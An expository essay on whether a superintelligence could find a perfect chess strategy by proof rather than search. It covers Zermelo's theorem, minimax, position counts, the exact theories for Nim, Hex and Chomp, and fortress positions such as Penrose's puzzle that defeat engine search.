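# Could a superintelligence find a perfect strategy for chess by reasoning instead of search?

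## What a perfect strategy is, and how reasoning differs from search

Chess is a two-player game of perfect information, which means both players can see everything on the board. They take turns, and chance plays no part once play begins. Every game of this kind that must end has a perfect strategy, which is a rule for choosing moves that guarantees at least the best result that can be forced from the starting position, whatever the opponent does. Nobody has found one for chess. The only known general method is to work through the positions that can arise, and chess has far too many for any computer. A superintelligence, meaning a hypothetical system far better than any human at all intellectual work but still bound by mathematics and physics, might conceivably find another way, such as proving facts about vast numbers of positions at once, as a geometer proves something about all triangles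 without measuring each one.

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) lists what a chess *position* has to include: where the pieces stand, whose move it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which determines the right to castle), what the last move was (which determines whether a pawn may capture en passant), and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move (fifty without either give a draw). The *game tree* of a position is a branching diagram of all the sequences of moves that can follow it. A *strategy*, in the sense used here, fixes a move for every situation in which the player using it has to move. The logician Joel David Hamkins told Knudson and Lamb, in *Episode 70* of their mathematics podcast, that "control the centre" is only a heuristic, since it leaves the actual move open.

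### Zermelo's theorem

In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published what most historians regard as the first formal theorem about games. In its modern form, the theorem implies that exactly one of these is true of chess: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both sides can force at least a draw. That result is the *game value* of the starting position.

Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated Zermelo's paper and found that most modern accounts get it partly wrong. Zermelo allowed games to go on for ever, and he was less interested in the three-way division than in how quickly a player can force a win. He argued that if White can force a win at all, White can do it in no more moves than there are positions, because a longer win would repeat some position, and White could have played the first time what worked the second time.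 Dénes Kőnig objected that Black might not play the same way both times. László Kalmár repaired the argument in a paper of 1928/29, which also clearly states the three-way division now called Zermelo's theorem.

The usual proof today is backward induction, which Schwalbe and Walker trace to a 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Its simplest form requires a game that must end. Chess has strictly met that condition only since 2014, when FIDE, the international federation, introduced an automatic draw after 75 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. The older fifty-move and threefold-repetition rules only let a player claim a draw. Labelle calculates in *The longest possible chess game* that no game can now last more than 8,848.5 moves. The game tree is therefore finite, and the proof can start from the positions where games end.

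We mark every finished game W, B or D, for a White win, a Black win or a draw. We then take any unmarked position from which every legal move leads to a marked position. If White is to move, we mark it W if at least one move leads to a W position, D if none does but at least one leads to a D position, and B otherwise. If Black is to move, we do the same with W and B swapped. As long as any position is unmarked, every move from the deepest unmarked position leads to a marked one, so we can continue until we mark the starting position. White can then win from any W position by always moving to another W position, because such a move always exists on White's turn and every Black move also leads to a W position. From a D position, each side can similarly avoid positions marked as wins for the opponent.

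Other proofs don't build a tree. Bruni, reviewing a paper in which Hamkins collected five of them, mentions one that uses De Morgan's law, the logical rule for denying statements of the form "there is" and "for every". White can force a win if there is a White move such that for every Black reply there is a White move, and so on, ending in a White win. If this is false, then for every White move there is a Black reply, and so on, ending in a draw or a Black win, so Black can force at least a draw. Hence either White can force a win or Black can force at least a draw, and the same holds with the colours exchanged. Together, these two statements give the theorem. *On Zermelo's theorem* (2016) contains both statements for two-player games in general, using the term "unbeatable" for a strategy that guarantees at least a draw.

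That argument takes a few lines and holds for a finite game of any size, but it doesn't show which of the three cases is true. Backward induction would settle this if anyone could carry it out. Shannon called the theorem "of the nature of an existence theorem" and said that no practical method was known for sorting positions into the three classes. Zermelo noted in 1913 that the status of the starting position was open. It is still open, and nobody has even ruled out a forced win for Black.

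### Three levels of solving

"Solving" a game can mean three different things, and Elon Musk's claim that superintelligence will solve chess could refer to any of them.

A game is *ultra-weakly solved* when someone has established the value of its starting position, even if nobody knows how to play perfectly. Hex is the standard example. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. *Infinite Hex is a draw* (2022) proves that the first player has a winning strategy on every finite board of the usual shape, without giving any of its moves. A game is *weakly solved* when someone has a perfect strategy from the starting position. Jonathan Schaeffer's team weakly solved checkers in 2007, and its value is a draw. A game is *strongly solved* when someone has perfect play from every legal position, including those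 that arise only after bad moves. Tic-tac-toe, with 5,478 positions, is strongly solved.

For the weak and strong levels, researchers also require the strategy to run on existing hardware in reasonable time. Without this condition, every finite game would already count as solved, because a few lines of code can describe backward induction. A perfect strategy guarantees only the game's value. If the value of chess is a draw, a strategy that draws against everybody is perfect, even if it fails to exploit a beginner's blunders.

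### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

An *engine*, a program that plays a game, usually works with numbers instead of the letters W, B and D. *Minimax* is the same backward marking done with numbers, where higher numbers are better for White. In Shannon's example, White can play A, B or C, and Black has three replies to each, which leads to nine positions, each with a number. Black picks the reply with the lowest number, which is +1 after A, −7 after B and −6 after C. White then plays A, which has the highest of these three numbers, so the value of the starting position is +1. If the numbers given to the nine positions are true results, this value is exact. In chess they are nearly always estimates, because the engine has to stop long before the end of the game. Shannon's rough formula for such estimates added up material, counting a queen as 9 and a rook as 5, and adjusted for weak pawns and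 mobility.

Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with less work. Suppose the program has finished with A, so White is sure of +1. The first reply it examines under B is worth −7, so Black can hold White to −7 or worse there. That makes B worse than A whatever the other two replies are worth, and the program skips them. If it also examines the −6 reply first under C, it skips two more and has examined only five of the nine tips. With an unlucky order, it might have to examine all nine. The name comes from two running bounds, alpha for what White has already secured elsewhere in the tree and beta for what Black has.

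With the best possible ordering, the number of tips a program must examine falls to roughly the square root of the full number. This is an enormous saving for large trees, but the part that remains is still enormous. The search also involves a little reasoning, since the program establishes that B is inferior without visiting two of the three positions under it.

### How many games, how many positions

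People often confuse two numbers that describe the size of chess. Shannon's 10^120 is a count of games. He estimated about 30 legal moves at each turn, so a White move and a Black reply give about 1,000 possibilities, and he assumed 40 such pairs in a typical game. He wrote that a machine checking one line of play per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 10^106 years. Shannon's count covers only games of ordinary length. Labelle puts the total number of possible games between 10^29241 and 10^34082.

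The other number, about 5 × 10^44, counts the legal positions, meaning those that legal moves can reach from the start. Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, estimated it by sampling. He built a numbered list of about 8.7 × 10^45 candidates that had to include every legal position, and drew two million of them at random. For each one, he and his collaborators, chiefly Peter Österlund with a purpose-built program, produced either a game leading to it or a proof that no such game exists. Between five and six per cent were legal. In the forum thread *On the number of chess positions*, Tromp gives the resulting estimate as 4.822 × 10^44, with a margin of about half a per cent. Cazenave (2022), in *Chess, Ludemes and Trees*, reports a proof by Daniel Gourion that fewer than 4 × 10^37 arrangements are possible without promoting pawns, so nearly all legal positions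 contain promoted pieces. A strong solution would have to cover every legal position, while a weak solution could ignore most of them.

Games outnumber positions because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. Even tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games but only 5,478 positions. With enough memory, a solver using backward induction needs to value each position only once, so it can store a table of positions instead of the whole game tree. For chess, that table would need 5 × 10^44 entries, which is a few millionths of the number of atoms in the Earth. No one could build it, but it is far smaller than the game tree, which would not fit in the universe even with one atom per node. Hamkins gave Knudson and Lamb the size of the tree as the reason perfect play is out of reach, which is a common argument, but backward induction does not require storing the tree.

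The smaller number applies only if a perfect strategy can depend on the position alone and ignore how the players reached it. The general definition does not require this. In *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search* (2026), for instance, a strategy may use the whole history of the game, and Kalmár had already distinguished rules that use only the current position from rules that also use the past. In chess, a strategy needs some history, because castling and en passant rights determine which moves are legal. Hamkins (2025) concluded in *Tactics versus strategies* that a winning or drawing rule needs no information about repetition or the fifty-move count, even though the draws based on them seem to require much more history.

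When White has a forced win, White can choose winning moves without looking at the fifty-move count. For any arrangement of the pieces, with its castling and en passant rights, from which White can win, there is a highest count at which White still wins. White always plays a move that wins at that count. The same move wins at any lower count, because White then has more time. The play cannot keep returning to the same arrangement, because the highest winning count rises with every quiet move. The *value* of a position can still depend on the current count, since a win that takes twenty quiet moves is not possible when only ten remain.

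### Search and reasoning

Put 21 counters on a table. Two players take turns removing one, two or three of them, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

One way to solve this is to list the positions, starting from the end. With no counters left, the player to move has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last one. With 1, 2 or 3 left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With 4 left, every move leaves 1, 2 or 3, so the player to move loses. With 5, 6 or 7 left, the player to move can leave 4, and wins. Continuing the list up to 21 shows that the player to move also loses with 8, 12, 16 or 20 left. The first player therefore wins by taking one counter, leaving 20. The list has 22 entries, counting the empty table, although 223,317 different games are possible.

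The other way is to use a rule, which is that the player always leaves a multiple of four. If the opponent then takes one, the player takes three; if two, the player takes two; if three, the player takes one. Each round removes exactly four counters, so the opponent faces a multiple of four every time, and the last multiple of four is zero. This proves the result for 21 counters and equally for 10^100 + 1, where nobody could finish a list. Most people would probably discover the rule by listing the first dozen positions and noticing the pattern. That is a good way to find it, but proving that the pattern continues beyond the list requires the pairing of one with three and two with two.

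Shannon would have called divisibility by four an exact evaluation function, meaning a simple calculation on the position that gives its true value. With such a function, a machine can play perfectly by looking one move ahead. He guessed, without offering a proof, that chess would probably never have a simple one, "because of the arbitrary and complicated nature of the rules".

*Search* finds the value of a position by generating the positions that can follow it, one by one, and comparing them. *Reasoning* establishes a fact about many positions at once, without visiting each of them. Some ways of choosing a move don't fit either description well.

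Shannon used the word "dictionary" for a stored table of positions and best moves. A player who consults it generates no successor positions and proves nothing. But somebody had to fill in the table, and if they did so by backward induction, that work was search. Preparation should count along with play when deciding whether a player used search, because otherwise anyone could turn search into something else by writing down the results.

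A *policy network* is harder to classify as reasoning or search. It is a neural network that takes a position and outputs a move, or a probability for each move, in one pass. Some chess networks learn to do this from millions of positions that a searching engine has already evaluated, so their training depends on search. But they also produce moves for positions that weren't in the training data, so they must have learned something general. The network doesn't guarantee that its moves are correct. It may be right in 99 positions out of 100, and its output doesn't show which one it got wrong. A good move also doesn't show how the network arrived at it. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) classified 84 groups of recent chess studies and made it a rule not to treat high move quality alone as evidence of look-ahead or planning. The same caution applies to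 reasoning in the sense used here. A policy network may play extremely well without searching during the game, but it doesn't solve chess unless someone can show that its moves are correct.

The most serious objection to distinguishing reasoning from search is that finding a proof is itself a search. A mathematician tries one approach, gets stuck, backs up and tries another, and a theorem-proving program does much the same through a tree of possible proof steps. That tree can be harder to search than the tree of chess because it is infinite. This objection is correct, and reasoning may take more work than searching positions when the shortest proof is long. But the two searches are over different things. Someone looking for the rule of four tries out ideas, and the number of ideas worth trying does not grow when the pile goes from 21 counters to 21 million, whereas someone listing positions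 has a million times more to do.

The objection also works in the other direction, because every completed search is a proof. The marked game tree proves the value of the starting position, with roughly one line for each position in the tree. Search and reasoning therefore differ in how long the proof is compared with the number of positions it covers. The full list is at one end of this range, and the rule of four is at the other. Alpha-beta pruning is near the search end, but not at it, as is the use of symmetry, which cuts tic-tac-toe from 5,478 positions to 765.

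As a working definition, a result comes from reasoning to the extent that the complete argument for it is much shorter than a list of the positions it settles. The complete argument includes every case that a person or machine checked and every table prepared beforehand. A result comes from search to the extent that the work grows in proportion to the number of positions. Both require proof, so finding a move that is only very likely to be best counts as neither, however it was found.

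Reasoning in this sense can also establish a game's value, or narrow it down, without producing a strategy. Shannon gave the example of chess with one rule changed, so that a player may pass instead of moving. In this game White can force at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of White's starting position and so has no winning move either. The proof examines no lines of play, and it doesn't give White a first move because it doesn't settle whether a winning one exists. It also fails for ordinary chess, where a player must move even when every move does harm.

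## Nim, Hex and Chomp: games settled by a proof

The rule of four settles a game with one pile of counters. Nim has several heaps, which makes it much harder to see what to aim for. On each turn a player takes one or more counters from a single heap, up to the whole heap. Whoever takes the last counter on the table wins. *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory* (Bouton, 1901) named the game and gave a perfect strategy for it in five pages.

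### Bouton's strategy for Nim

The strategy starts by writing the size of each heap in binary, which builds numbers out of ones, twos, fours, eights and so on. The player then adds the heaps without carrying, so that a column gets 0 if it contains an even number of 1s and 1 if it contains an odd number. Bouton called a position "safe" if every column comes to 0. A player who can leave a safe position once can do so on every later turn, and wins. For heaps of 3, 5 and 7 the sum looks like this:

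| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum without carrying | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the ones column is odd. Taking one counter from any of the three heaps makes it even, so there are three winning first moves. Say the player takes one from the 7, leaving 3, 5 and 6, and the opponent takes four from the 5, leaving 3, 1 and 6. Now the fours column is odd. Only the 6 (110) has a 1 there, and changing that digit to 0 turns it into 2 (010), so the player takes four counters from it and leaves 3, 1 and 2. If the opponent removes the heap of 3, the player takes one from the heap of 2, leaving two single counters. The opponent has to take one, and the player takes the other.

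The proof that this always works relies on two facts. First, the opponent can never turn one safe position into another. A move changes exactly one heap, so it changes at least one binary digit of that heap, and the column containing that digit goes from even to odd. Second, the player can always turn an unsafe position into a safe one. The player finds the leftmost odd column, picks a heap with a 1 in that column, and flips that heap's digit in every odd column, which makes all the columns even. The new number is smaller than the old one because its leftmost changed digit went from 1 to 0, which outweighs any changes to its right (1000 is more than 0111), so the player can reach it by removing counters. The empty table is a safe position, so the opponent can never be the one to empty it. Since the counters must run out, the player takes the last one.

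Bouton counted 35 safe positions among the 680 ways to set up three heaps of 1 to 15 counters, so the first player can win about 95 per cent of them. He also covered the version in which whoever takes the last counter loses. The strategy is the same until it would leave only heaps of one counter. The player must then leave an odd number of those heaps instead of an even number. Paul E. More had shown Bouton an equivalent method for that version in 1899, but could not prove that it worked.

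Nim with heaps of 3, 5 and 7 counters has only 192 positions, few enough to list. With ten heaps of a million counters, it has about 10^60, far more than chess. Yet a person with a pencil could still play perfectly by writing the heap sizes as ten 20-digit binary numbers and checking 20 columns, because the work grows with the number of digits. Some neural networks trained on Nim have failed to learn this rule. Still, Nim shows that a game can have a huge number of positions and be within reach of reasoning.

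### The Sprague–Grundy theorem

Roland Sprague in 1936 and Patrick Grundy in 1939 independently extended Bouton's theory to other *impartial* games, in which both players have the same moves available in every position. Their result applies to impartial games that must end and in which a player who cannot move loses. By the Sprague–Grundy theorem, every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap, whose size is the position's *Grundy value*.

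To find a position's value, we list the values of the positions reachable in one move and take the smallest whole number, starting from 0, missing from the list. In the game where players remove one, two or three counters, an empty pile has value 0. A pile of one can only become empty, so its value is 1. Likewise, a pile of two has value 2 and a pile of three has value 3. A pile of four can become a pile of three, two or one, with values 3, 2 and 1, so its value is 0. The pattern repeats, so a pile's value is the remainder when the number of counters is divided by four.

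The theorem becomes useful when several games are played side by side and each turn is a move in one of them. We add their values without carrying, as with Nim heaps. Piles of 21, 14 and 7 have values 1, 2 and 3, which add to 0, so the player to move loses, though they would win with any one of those piles alone. This works because a position of value 3 always has moves to values 2, 1 and 0, like a heap of three. It may also have a move to a higher value, which no Nim heap has, but then the opponent can move straight back to 3.

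The theorem doesn't make the values easy to find. In Sprouts, an impartial game in which players draw curves between dots, researchers still find them by search. *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (2025) presents a solver about 10,000 times faster than its predecessor. The new solver settled 42 more positions, nearly doubling the number of known outcomes.

Chess doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. White cannot move Black's pieces, so the game isn't impartial. A player with no legal move loses only if their king is in check; otherwise the game is a draw by stalemate. The theorem is also most useful when a game splits into independent parts, which chess positions seldom do because a queen or a bishop can act across the whole board.

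### Why the first player wins at Hex

Hex isn't impartial either, since each player places stones of their own colour. The Danish poet and scientist Piet Hein invented it in 1942, and the mathematician John Nash reinvented it a few years later as a graduate student. Nobody has a formula for Hex like Bouton's for Nim, but Nash proved who wins without working out how, using an argument now called *strategy stealing*.

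Red moves first and tries to join the top edge of the board to the bottom, while Blue tries to join left to right. The argument needs to rule out draws, and *A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) sketches a proof that does this by following the lines between red and blue cells. If the board is filled with stones in any way, you can walk along these lines from the top left corner, where a red edge meets a blue one, keeping red on your left and blue on your right. Three cells meet at every junction. You arrive between a red cell and a blue cell, and whichever colour the third one is, exactly one way forward keeps the colours on the correct sides. You can't return to a junction, because three cells in two colours have at most two red-blue lines between them, and you have already used both.

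The board is finite, so you must leave it at another corner. You can't leave at the bottom right, because the colours there are the wrong way round. If you leave at the top right, the blue stones on your right form a chain from the left edge to the right edge, so Blue has won. If you leave at the bottom left, the red stones on your left form a chain from top to bottom, so Red has won. This proof would fail on a board of squares, because four cells can meet at a point and two diagonal lines of stones can block each other.

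The argument also relies on the fact that an extra stone of your own colour never hurts you. It can only help complete your chain or block your opponent's. If your strategy later calls for a move on the cell that stone occupies, you already have the cell, so you play anywhere else and treat the new stone as the extra.

Now suppose that Blue, moving second, had a winning strategy. Red could place a stone at random, ignore it, and pretend to be the second player. Red would then answer each of Blue's moves using Blue's own strategy, reflected to swap top and bottom with left and right. The extra stone can't hurt Red, so Red would win. This contradicts the assumption that Blue's strategy beats anything Red does, so Blue has no winning strategy. Since draws are impossible, Red must have one by Zermelo's theorem.

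This argument proves the result for the usual 11×11 board and for a board with a million cells on each side, but it doesn't show which moves win. Red's random stone is part of a hypothetical case that the proof rules out, and playing a random stone in a real game can lose. On the 10×10 board, for example, opening in the corner at a1 loses.

### How far explicit Hex strategies reach

Red can win easily on a 3×3 board by starting in the centre. Two empty cells then link that stone to the top edge, and two more link it to the bottom. If Blue takes one cell of a pair, Red takes the other. Hex players call this kind of link a *bridge*, and the known strategies for larger boards combine many bridges with similar but more complicated links.

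People have solved some Hex openings by hand. According to *Solving 7×7 Hex*, Yang and colleagues solved several openings on the 7×7 board and one on the 8×8, and Yang solved a 9×9 opening in 2003. One winning opening with a complete set of replies is enough to weakly solve a board. Yang divided the board into regions that the player could handle separately.

The Computer Hex research group at the University of Alberta used computers to solve every opening on the 8×8 board in March 2009 and every opening on the 9×9 board in April 2012. In March 2013 it showed that a centre opening wins on the 10×10 board. By 2010 its program could solve all the 7×7 openings in ten minutes and all the 8×8 openings in 30 hours, but a single 9×9 opening could take up to a month. The hardest 9×9 opening later took 111 days.

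Hayward (2022), in *hex etc*, a talk on open problems, listed two winning openings on the 10×10 board, or four counting mirror images. At the time, nobody knew a winning strategy or even a winning first move for 11×11 or any larger square board. Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza (2026), in *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards*, still describe explicit strategies as limited to relatively small boards. They proved by hand that the first player on a 5×5 board can guarantee a winning chain of at most seven stones and cannot guarantee a shorter one, which confirmed a conjecture from 2004.

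Programs that solve Hex rely on reasoning as well as search. Some empty cells are "dead", meaning that no stone there could affect who wins, so a program can fill them in and stop considering them. Fabiano and Hayward (2020), in *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune*, proved that more than a hundred new patterns for filling in cells are correct. On three 8×8 test openings, their preferred set of new rules reduced the number of positions searched by about 5 per cent, but the time spent looking for patterns cancelled most of the gain. They expect more benefit on larger boards, where ruling out one move can remove a much bigger part of the search tree.

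The difficulty disappears on a board with unequal sides, where the player whose edges are closer together has an explicit winning strategy. Hayward's version divides the cells into pairs, 21 of them on a 6×7 board, and the player answers every move by taking the other cell in that pair. A beginner on that side could win on a 10×11 board by consulting a diagram, but nobody knows how to win on 11×11.

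Bridg-It, in which players join dots with lines, is similar to Hex but also much easier. *On 3-terminal positions in Hex* (Demer and Selinger, 2025) shows how closely the two are related. We can redraw either game as a network of points and links, in which the players take turns to claim points. In Bridg-It a point belongs to at most two links, and an efficient method finds the winner of any position. Nobody knows an efficient method for arbitrary positions in Hex, where a point can belong to three links.

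### Chomp

Chomp players share a rectangular chocolate bar whose top left square is poisoned. On each turn, a player chooses a square and eats it along with every remaining square that is neither above it nor to its left. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses.

Strategy stealing works for Chomp too. Suppose the first player bites off only the bottom right square. If that move wins, the first player has a winning opening. If it doesn't, the opponent has a winning reply. But any bite from a full bar removes the bottom right square, so the first player could have opened with that reply, left the same chocolate, and won. Hence the first player can win on every bar larger than one square, though the argument doesn't show which bite to take.

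A winning strategy is known for some bars, and *Structural Results for 4 x n Chomp* (2026) lists the easy cases. On a bar with one row, the first player eats everything except the poison. On a bar with two rows, the first player eats only the corner square diagonally opposite the poison, and then always leaves the poisoned row one square longer than the other. On a square bar, the first player bites at the square diagonally next to the poison, which leaves an L with two equal arms, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm.

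Chomp is already much harder with three rows. David Gale, who introduced the game in 1974, asked whether the winning first move is always unique. Ken Thompson showed that it isn't by finding two winning first moves on the 8×10 bar. But *Unique Winning Opening Move in Three-Row Chomp* (Sheiner, 2026) proves that each of the infinitely many three-row bars has exactly one. Sheiner used AI tools to explore the problem and the proof checker Lean to verify the result. Players still have to find the move on a particular bar, though, by filling in a table from smaller cases. The standard algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the bar's length, and the number of positions grows at the same rate.

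Larger bars show even less order. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), which reports joint work by people and machines, answers a challenge to find a bar with at least three winning first moves. The 10×42 bar, which has about 16 billion positions, has exactly three: row 5, column 36; row 7, column 30; and row 8, column 26. The paper calls computation "the only known access" to winning moves, so AI had still not produced a general rule by August 2026.

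### Whether the missing strategy has to be hard to find

It can be easy to prove that a player has a good strategy, yet arbitrarily hard to find it. In *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, Bodwin and Grossman (2019) take any game and add an opening turn in which one player chooses which side to play. In chess, that player would choose White or Black before the first move. They can secure at least a draw, because Zermelo's theorem implies that at least one colour can force a draw or better. But nobody has proved this for either colour, so the player doesn't know which to choose.

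This example is artificial, so Bodwin and Grossman also studied two natural families of games, one containing Hex and the other containing Chomp. They proved that no efficient method can find the winning move in every game of either family unless efficient methods also exist for a long list of other problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. For the family containing Hex, they showed how to turn any Hex position into a game in which a winning first move reveals who wins that position.

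That theorem is about whole families and doesn't show that ordinary Hex is hard. Bodwin and Grossman point out that a talented player who starts from an empty board might be able to win without ever entering the difficult positions. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey, treats an efficient description of the first player's winning strategy in Hex as an open problem. A superintelligence might find one that works on every board, and no known theorem rules this out.

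### Why strategy stealing fails in chess

Strategy stealing needs a move that never harms the player who makes it, such as the random stone in Hex or the nibble in Chomp. Shannon's variant of chess has such a move because players may pass, but ordinary chess does not. White can sometimes waste a move in ordinary chess. For instance, White can advance the king's pawn one square, wait for Black to advance the opposite pawn two squares, and then advance the first pawn another square. This gives the same position as when both sides begin by moving their king's pawns two squares, except that it is Black's turn, so the players have swapped roles. But this only works if Black makes that reply, and a proof has to cover all of Black's replies.

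There are also positions in which a player loses because they have to move. Chess players call this *zugzwang*, German for "compulsion to move". Suppose White has only a king on d5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has only a king on f4 and a pawn on e5. (Columns are lettered from White's left, and rows are numbered from White's side.) Each king protects its own pawn and attacks the other one. The pawns block each other, so the player to move must move their king, and every legal king move leaves their pawn unprotected. The opponent takes it and goes on to promote the remaining pawn. Whoever has to move therefore loses, but if both players could pass, neither would have to give up their pawn.

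A stolen strategy has to keep working until the game is over, so the proof needs a free move to be harmless throughout, and these four pieces show that it isn't always. Positions like this mostly arise near the end of the game, and nearly all chess players think, probably correctly, that moving first is an advantage. White might be able to avoid every harmful zugzwang from the starting position, but nobody knows how to show this without examining the lines of play, which is the search that the argument was meant to avoid. Even a successful proof would only rule out a forced win for Black, as in Shannon's variant.

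### A structure that survives every move

Bouton's strategy for Nim works because every move by the opponent makes at least one even column odd, and the player can always make all the columns even again. The player can also answer every move in Hex on a 10×11 board, by taking the other cell of the pair the opponent has just played in, and in Chomp, by making the arms of the L equal again. In each game the player needs to remember only one property of the position, and a move that restores it is a winning move.

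Only a weaker property holds for a square Hex board and a general Chomp bar. An extra stone in Hex never hurts its owner, and any first bite in Chomp includes the corner square that the smallest bite would take. These facts show that moving first can't be a disadvantage, but they don't give the player a condition to restore after the opponent's move, so they provide no way to choose a reply.

Even the weaker kind of structure is hard to find in chess. Pawns can't move backward, captures can remove the pieces a plan depends on, and a king guarding a pawn may have to abandon it next turn. Nobody has found a property of the starting position that one side can restore after every move by the other and that guarantees that side a win or a draw.

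## Blocked chess positions: where a short argument beats deep search

Some chess positions, called *fortresses*, have a property that one side can preserve whatever the other does. The weaker side may be far behind in material, but the stronger side cannot break through. A person can sometimes prove in a few sentences that a fortress holds, while an engine examines hundreds of millions of positions and still evaluates the position as lost for the weaker side.

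### Penrose's position

The best-known example is a position from the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, whose new Penrose Institute published it in March 2017 as a challenge to people and machines. White is to move.

| | Locked in place | Free to move |
|---|---|---|
| White | pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6 | king on e2 |
| Black | king on a6, queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5 | bishops on e5, f4 and g3 |

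White can draw by moving the king back and forth between e2 and f3. As long as White's pawns stay where they are, Black can move nothing except the bishops. The only empty square next to Black's king is b7, which White's c6 pawn guards. Black's own pieces block the queen and both rooks. Every black pawn is blocked and has nothing to capture, because White's king can't legally step onto a square that a pawn attacks.

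All three bishops can move freely, but only on dark squares. White's pawns stand on light squares, so no bishop can attack them. The squares e2 and f3 are also light, so no bishop can check the king there or occupy either square. White therefore always has a safe king move and never has to move a pawn, and the game ends in a draw by repetition or by one of the move-count rules.

White can't force a win either, because Black can keep a bishop guarding c7, the next square the c6 pawn must cross to promote. White has seven legal moves at the start. The four king moves draw, and *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) notes that the other three lose. Taking either rook lets Black's queen out, and pushing the pawn to c7 lets Black's king move to b7.

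### Why deeper search doesn't help

With the usual values of 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop and 1 for a pawn, Black has 33 points and White has 4. Black can't capture anything and White shouldn't, so the difference is still 29 wherever an engine stops along White's best lines, and minimax carries that number back to the start. Stockfish 8 still gave −28 after five minutes, according to Doggers, in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*

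*Penrose Puzzle*, a forum thread begun by zenpawn, includes the log of one engine's search. The engine examined 592 million positions, and its score stayed at −27.98 from depth 17 to depth 63, counting each side's moves separately. That was too shallow to reach a draw by the fifty-move rule, which takes 100 such moves. Repetition gives a draw sooner, but Black can delay it by moving its three bishops into new arrangements. In ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017), Frederic Friedel reported that removing one bishop didn't help, but after he removed two, the old engine Fritz 13 found the draw within seconds.

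The bishops allow a huge number of possible games but very few positions. The Penrose Institute said that they force a computer into a search that outgrows all the computing power on Earth, which is a fair description of the number of games. If Black has about 20 bishop moves each time, there are roughly 10^65 ways to play 50 of them. But with everything else locked, the white king and up to three bishops can be arranged in fewer than 300,000 ways, even counting whose move it is. In zenpawn's thread, the chess programmer H. G. Muller estimated that a computer could evaluate all these positions in about a tenth of a second. It would first have to work out by reasoning which pieces can never move.

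### What Penrose concluded

Penrose has long argued that human understanding isn't computation. He told the *Telegraph* that the mind can do things that even the most powerful supercomputer cannot, and suggested that quantum effects in the brain might be responsible. The institute hoped to scan the brains of people who solved the puzzle quickly. Penrose wrote that a chess computer "just assumes a black win", in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020).

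The position doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Muller replied that an engine's failure shows only that nobody has programmed it for such positions, since programmers build engines to beat other engines. Friedel pointed out that an engine playing White would probably hold the draw anyway. In the log, the engine ranked a king move first at every depth from 2 to 63, so its choice was right even though it scored the position wrongly.

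An older position is a better test, because the wrong score there leads to the wrong move. White has only a king and eight pawns, which form an unbroken chain across the board on a3, b4, c5, d4, e3, f4, g5 and h6. A black pawn stands directly in front of each one. Behind these pawns Black has a king, two rooks and a bishop, none of which can get through. White can draw by moving the king around behind the chain, but the b4 pawn can also take a rook on a5. According to Penrose, Deep Thought, the forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue, took the rook and lost.

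Hartston (1996), in *Chess / Deep Blue seizure*, explained that most computers would take the rook because being one rook behind looks better than being two behind. The capture moves the pawn off b4, so Black can eventually break through by advancing the b5 pawn. Hartston then replaced the b4 pawn with a white bishop. Taking the rook still loses, and a person who understood the first position can see why, but programs with a special rule for complete pawn chains failed again. He thought this kind of generalisation was harder for machines than the fortress itself.

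### Programs that recognise fortresses

Programmers had discussed the pawn chain in a newsgroup the year before. Whittington (1995), in *Computer Judgment*, estimated that writing code to recognise it would take him about two days. Walter Ravenek had already written such code for his program Arthur. It checked for a continuous chain of pawns, none of which the stronger side could capture. He switched it off because it slowed the program and hardly ever mattered. Another contributor ran an ordinary program on a 33 MHz Macintosh, and after an hour and twenty minutes it moved the king instead of taking the rook.

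A more general method uses the fact that an engine's score normally rises as it searches deeper into a won position. In *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, Guid and Bratko (2012) took twelve fortresses from an endgame manual and ran two leading engines, Rybka and Houdini, to depth 20. In all twelve, the scores stopped changing appreciably beyond a certain depth. Flat scores are useful evidence of a fortress, but not proof. In another position they tested, the scores of the leading moves were just as flat, yet White can win by sacrificing two of the three remaining pawns. Rybka in its normal mode did not choose the first sacrifice even at depth 30.

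Learning can also help. Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind assembled 53 positions, including Penrose's, variations on it and other fortresses, and tested how well AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, could evaluate them. It got fewer than 4 per cent right. They then had it start half of its practice games from a set of puzzles that included these positions, without giving it the answers, and it got 96 per cent right. When the practice positions were set at different stages of the fifty-move count, it got them all right. They concluded that there was "no fundamental or incomputable problem" in such puzzles.

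The baseline is uncertain, since a later comparison in the same paper gives AlphaZero about 41 per cent with the same amount of search. The paper's test of generalisation is more informative. AlphaZero got 88 per cent right when the test used variations held out at random, but only 12 per cent when Penrose's 2017 position and all its variations were held out, although it had practised on a similar fortress that Penrose also devised. The argument about light and dark squares applies to all those variations, and AlphaZero doesn't seem to have learned anything that general.

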